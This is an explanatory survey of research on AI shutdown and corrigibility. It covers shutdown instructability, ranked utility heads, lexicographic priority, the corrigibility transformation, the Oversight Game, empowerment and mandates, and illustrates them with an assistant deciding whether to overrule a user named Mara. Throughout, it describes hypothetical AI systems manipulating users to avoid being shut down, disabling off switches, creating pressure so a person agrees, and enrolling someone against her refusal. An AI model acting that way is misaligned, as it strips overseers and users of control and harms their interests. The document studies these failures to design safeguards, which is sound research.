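Being able to order a machine to shut down gives people little control if the machine can talk them out of giving the order. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions that together keep a person in control of a shutdown. Their running example is a chatbot that tries to keep people talking. When a user wants to leave, it could steer the conversation to change her mind, or close the window and open a new one.

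H = 0 means that she asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the machine and any other programs it has started shut down. U is her utility, where 0 is neutral.

- *Obedience* means that P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that we set her request to "shut down" by hand instead of waiting for her to make it, so the machine must stop even for a request it would never have expected.
- *Vigilance* means that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the machine continue has a lower expected value than stopping it.
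- *Caution* means that E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0, so that on average stopping the machine doesn't leave her below the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt call a machine *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and keeps the human using it vigilant. They prove that the human's expected utility from such a machine is never negative.

Caution stops an assistant from getting a person's agreement by making refusal worse. Suppose that before asking Mara about the course, the assistant gives notice at her job so that she will have time to study. Refusing is now worth −25 to her and a bad course is worth −20, so a well-informed Mara says yes even to a bad course, and the assistant obeys her.

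A vigilant Mara may turn down any number of good courses of action, but she must never accept a bad one. Refusing because she is tired therefore doesn't affect the guarantee, while a single tired "yes" can break it. The definition also allows some manipulation. A machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and vigilant people would still let it run because it did more good than harm.

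An alternative is a machine that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment* and show that it can be far from control. One version of their chatbot manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite, which is what she originally wanted, so it counts as aligned. If she stops caring about the conversation and simply wants the chatbot to do as she says, the same chatbot fails her every time. Shutdown alignment doesn't protect her from such changes of mind. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are exactly what does, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

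An assistance game (CIRL) leads to shutdown alignment under four conditions:

- The machine knows her preferences by the time it decides whether to stop.
- Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
- She never asks for a shutdown that she doesn't need.
- Apart from her preferences, it has observed everything she has.

Mara breaks the third condition whenever she refuses a good course because she is tired. The second and fourth conditions would also fail for many real assistants.

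Shutdown alignment implies obedience only under further assumptions. The machine must be cautious, its decision must determine whether it shuts down, and it must not shut down all the time. Whenever the person asks it to stop, it must also assign some probability to her being right. A machine that must never continue wrongly then has to stop, because it can't rule out that she is right. Mara's assistant doesn't have to stop, because it tolerates being wrong. After her refusal it was 84% sure of the course, and it accepted a 16% chance of a bad year because the average outcome was positive. Even with all these assumptions, the result covers only the requests that people actually make, not every request they could make.

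Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximizes any reward the designer chooses, as long as the machine meets all three conditions. It works by construction, but vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function would have little need for her instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, or training the machine to prefer small and reversible actions. Obedience is easier because it requires no knowledge of her values, but it does require a definition of "shut down", which is hard to specify if the machine has passed its work on to other machines.

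### Deference ahead of everything else

The weight λ on Mara's autonomy protected her only while it exceeded the benefit the assistant expected from overruling her. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi ranks deference above every benefit. His assistant has five separate scores, which he calls utility heads, for deference, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and the task itself, in that order of priority. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure on a higher-priority score.

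Suppose the course is worth between −20 and +20 to Mara, and the weights are 83, 60, 42, 41 and 1. These weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions if every avoidable effect gets the full penalty. Deference scores +1 if the assistant waits for her and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. Acting alone therefore scores 2 × 83 = 166 less on deference than waiting does. It could gain at most 2 × 42 + 41 + 2 × 20 = 165 on truthfulness, effects and the task, so the assistant waits at any confidence and any error rate.

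Nayebi proves that this holds however the assistant and the person divide the relevant information between them, which removes the problem Garber and colleagues found when the assistant knew things the person didn't. But the assistant's waiting benefits the person only if she uses it well. To show that she benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

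The guarantee weakens if the assistant has to learn its scores. With the weights above, the chance of a failure is at most about 2.3 times the combined error in learning and planning, so an error of 0.1 allows failures in up to 23% of cases. Wider gaps between the weights would lower that limit. Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but the gaps must then also exceed anything the assistant could gain later. His conditions imply that the assistant must value each round at less than an eleventh of the one before. An assistant that discounted so steeply would give almost no weight to where a year's course might lead.

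An attacker could also overwrite the scores. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine for every altered machine whether it will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Auditors can still check a machine's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar ranking by a different argument. They ask what a machine would have to learn from people's preferences to obey a shutdown order, and find that the value of shutting down must depend on whether the person has ordered it. If the training data don't record the order, the machine learns whichever answer was more common, and will then either resist every shutdown or try to bring one about.

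Benavoli and colleagues build compliance into the machine's preferences with a *lexicographic* utility, which works like alphabetical order. The machine first compares actions by whether they comply with the command, and looks at the tasks only to break ties. Economists call such preferences non-Archimedean, since no number of small gains adds up to the larger one. A fixed bonus for complying would not guarantee obedience. A bonus of 10 outweighs a task worth 4, but three such tasks are worth 12, so the machine would disobey to finish them. An infinite bonus would leave the machine with no preference for a better task over a worse one, because infinity plus 4 is no larger than infinity plus 3.

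This works for shutdown because the order is fairly clear, but much less well for vaguer rules. If "do not kill" came first in the ranking, a robot might refuse to drive because every journey carries a small chance of killing someone.

Benavoli and colleagues also want people to be able to say that they can't compare two options. Developers usually make raters pick one, and someone who can't rank the options may choose differently on different days. If Mara had to choose between a course and free evenings and kept changing her answer, the assistant would raise its estimate of her error rate and give her next refusal less weight. An option to answer "neither" would prevent this.

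### A goal that accepts correction

The designs so far constrain a machine that would otherwise resist. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the goal so that resisting brings no advantage. The method starts from any goal, good or bad, and gives the machine a free choice between accepting and ignoring corrections. For each action, the machine predicts how well it would do on the original goal if it ignored them. Its new reward is that prediction, whatever it really does, plus a small bonus δ for accepting corrections:

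new reward = Q(action, if it ignored corrections) + δ × (1 if it accepts them, otherwise 0)

Q is the total reward the machine predicts under the original goal. The machine maximizes only its immediate reward, so it has no future reward to protect. It can still plan well because the prediction covers the long run.

Suppose finishing a job is worth 10, unplugging the off switch subtracts 1, and the person will stop the job if she can. Let δ be 0.1.

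| What the machine does | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the job and ignores corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Does the job and accepts corrections | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplugs the switch and ignores corrections | 9 | 9 |
| Unplugs the switch and accepts corrections | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the machine does best by ignoring her, but under the new one it does the job in the same way and stops when she tells it to. Hudson proves that, until a correction arrives, the machine performs as well as before, provided that the original goal doesn't reward resistance for its own sake and that the world doesn't react to which goal the machine has. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require the machine to aim at people's preferences. It would work even for an assistant whose estimate of θ was badly wrong, which is when correction matters most.

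The evidence so far comes from two small grid worlds. In the first, a machine on its way to a target could disable tiles that might shut it down, and Hudson wanted it to disable only the illegitimate ones. Machines with the transformed goal usually did this, while those trained in four other ways almost never did. In the second, a machine picked fruit and could receive an update that made it leave unripe fruit alone. Machines with the transformed goal did best. Those given a large reward for receiving updates came close, but they sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside them to go and get updated.

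Hudson acknowledges several gaps. The method gives a machine no reason to avoid disabling the off switch if doing so has no downside, so engineers have to give interference a downside. The machine may do permanent harm before anyone corrects it. It also accepts corrections only through "proper channels", which the designers define. This is the main weakness for Mara, because her assistant could accept every update from its developer and still treat her "no" as an ordinary observation, unless the developer had made her refusal one of the proper channels.

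### When the machine decides whether to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves an existing AI system unchanged and adds a second layer that learns when to involve a person. At each step, the system proposes an action. The layer chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, while the person simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. Her oversight takes effect only if the layer asked; otherwise the action goes ahead.

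Overman and Bayati do this to model situations in which forcing a machine to stop would be too expensive or impossible. They prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, when the layer gains by playing instead of asking, the person is never worse off as a result. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, as in the assistance game, which makes the result true by definition. Their shared reward subtracts a penalty for unsafe actions and small amounts for asking and overseeing.

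In a grid world with patches of lava, the penalty for an accident was 50 and the two small amounts were 0.1 each. If oversight always prevents the accident, asking is worthwhile when the chance of an accident is above 0.4% (0.2/50). The rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero during training, although the simulated person could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. By the end of training, the players intervened on about 28% of steps.

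A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which a user gives an AI agent an incomplete request, such as a trade order that doesn't say how much to buy. After training, the layer asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. These figures are impressive, but a second language model played the person, and the researchers had marked the risky points in advance.

The Oversight Game doesn't give people the last word. It could protect Mara if its designers listed "enrolling someone who has refused" among the unsafe actions. Her protection would then depend on their list and the size of the penalty. If the layer wrongly judged a step safe, she couldn't stop it.

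### Helping without a full estimate

Some designs need to know much less about what people want, such as an assistant that aims to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they have. A common measure of this ability is *empowerment*, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens afterwards. If Mara is equally likely to say yes or no and the assistant follows her answer, her answer carries one bit of information about whether she ends up on the course, but it carries none if the assistant enrols her whatever she says. The measure is close to a numerical version of the decision test, and calculating it doesn't require estimating what the course is worth to her.

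The assistant can also increase the number of futures open to Mara in advance. If the deadline is tonight and she hasn't filled in the form, she will soon have only one possible future, in which she misses it. If the assistant fills in the form and leaves it for her to submit, she has two, because she can still choose whether to send it in.

Problems arise when the assistant looks further ahead. Suppose the course would let Mara choose between eight careers instead of two. She would gain log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2 bits of choice later, more than the one bit she loses if the assistant ignores her tonight. An assistant that simply added up the bits would enrol her against her will to give her more choice. It would also value eight careers she would hate as highly as eight she would love, and it might refuse to carry out her Sunday instruction to hold her place on the course overnight, because people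 who commit themselves deliberately give up options.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes another approach, in which AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, and the people affected negotiate and agree on those norms. We already rely on such norms with people. An accountant doesn't sign a client up for a pension scheme the client has rejected, however good the scheme is, and nobody has to measure how much the client minds. A similar norm would stop an assistant from overruling Mara even if it was right about her.

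Norms bind an assistant only to the extent that people agree on its role. If Mara's employer supplied the assistant, the employer might see it as a career adviser with a duty to keep staff qualified, while Mara might see it as a secretary. A role can also include authority over people, as a teacher's role does over pupils. The approach therefore gives Mara the last word only if the negotiated norms give it to her.

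An explicit mandate is more specific than a role. Mara could allow her assistant to search for courses, hold places for a week and spend up to £50, but keep the decision to enrol for herself. Even if the assistant were 99% confident, it could recommend a course but not enrol her.

Dias Ferreira distinguishes a mandate, which covers what an assistant may do for someone, from ownership, which covers who keeps it running and can shut it down. A company may run an assistant while a customer controls its mandate. If the customer revokes the mandate, the assistant loses its authority to act for her, but it may keep running on the company's computers. The company can also shut the assistant down against the customer's wishes. A user who has only one of these powers should know which one it is.

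The value of a mandate depends on how carefully the person consented to it. If Mara ticked a box that said "manage my education" without reading further, the assistant could enrol her within its written authority, and she would have had the last word on something she hadn't thought about.

### The two tests

The table applies two tests to each design: whether the outcome follows what she wants (the preference test) and whether it follows what she decides (the decision test).

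| Design | Preference test | Decision test |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded stop | Depends on the machine's estimate, except when she uses the stop | Passes for shutdown, unless the machine can avoid the button |
| Shutdown instructability | Passes as far as she knows when to stop the machine | Passes for shutdown, including requests nobody expected |
| Nayebi's ranked scores | Passes through her answers, if she answers well | Passes for every proposal, if the scores are accurate |
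| Lexicographic priority for shutdown | Depends on the machine's estimate of the task | Passes for shutdown, but not for other refusals |
| Corrigibility transformation | Depends on the original goal | Passes for whoever controls the proper channels |
| Oversight Game | Depends on which actions the designers list as unsafe | Fails whenever the machine doesn't ask |
| Empowerment | Passes only through what she does with her options | Passes for immediate choices, but can fail when later options outweigh them |
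| Role norms | Passes through her instructions and what the norms protect | Passes if the norms make her decision binding |
| Explicit mandate | Passes through what she authorizes | Passes for anything outside the mandate, and for revoking it |

Almost no design fully passes both tests. The designs that do best on the decision test leave it to the person to make her decisions match her preferences, so she gets what she wants only if she knows what that is and says so.

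### What obedience costs

The most obvious drawback is that the machine must obey people even when they are mistaken. For Mara the loss was small, about 0.3 on average at a confidence of 99%. It is much larger when one order affects many people. Carey and Everitt note that simply switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous. If someone stole an operator's password and ordered such a system to shut down on a freezing night, an obedient system would cut off the heating of a whole city. A system that first estimated whether the operator really wanted a shutdown could avoid the disaster, but a faulty system could use the same estimate to ignore a genuine order.

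People can have a binding veto without a binding power to direct, so an assistant can accept every "no" and still decline to carry out a harmful order. This covers most malicious requests to a personal assistant, and Carey and Everitt accept that designers will sometimes have to limit users' control in this way. It doesn't help with the electricity network, where stopping causes the harm. There the designers have to decide beforehand who may order a stop, perhaps requiring two operators to agree, and prepare a safe state for the system to fall back to. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which people can safely switch off because a qualified pilot is there to take over.

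Deference also takes people's time and makes the machine less useful. If an assistant waits for Mara's approval on 50 small actions a day and each interruption is worth −0.05 to her, a week of asking adds up to −17.5, a loss larger than her gain from a good course. Standing permissions for routine tasks would remove most of that loss. In Garber and colleagues' file-deleting example, always asking also lowered the average result because the assistant couldn't tell the user what it knew. Better communication would more than recover that loss while leaving the decision with the user.

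The hardest problem to remove is that the assistant has to interpret the order. When Mara says "no" to the course, she may be rejecting the subject, the start date or the price. An assistant that took her to mean "not this term" could enrol her in January and record that it had obeyed. To interpret her words, it has to use a model of what people usually mean, so it still relies on the inference that a binding decision was supposed to replace. Designers can reduce the harm by having the assistant read refusals broadly and permissions narrowly, and ask her whenever two reasonable readings would lead to different actions. It will then ask more questions, and it may still fail to detect that her words have a second reading.
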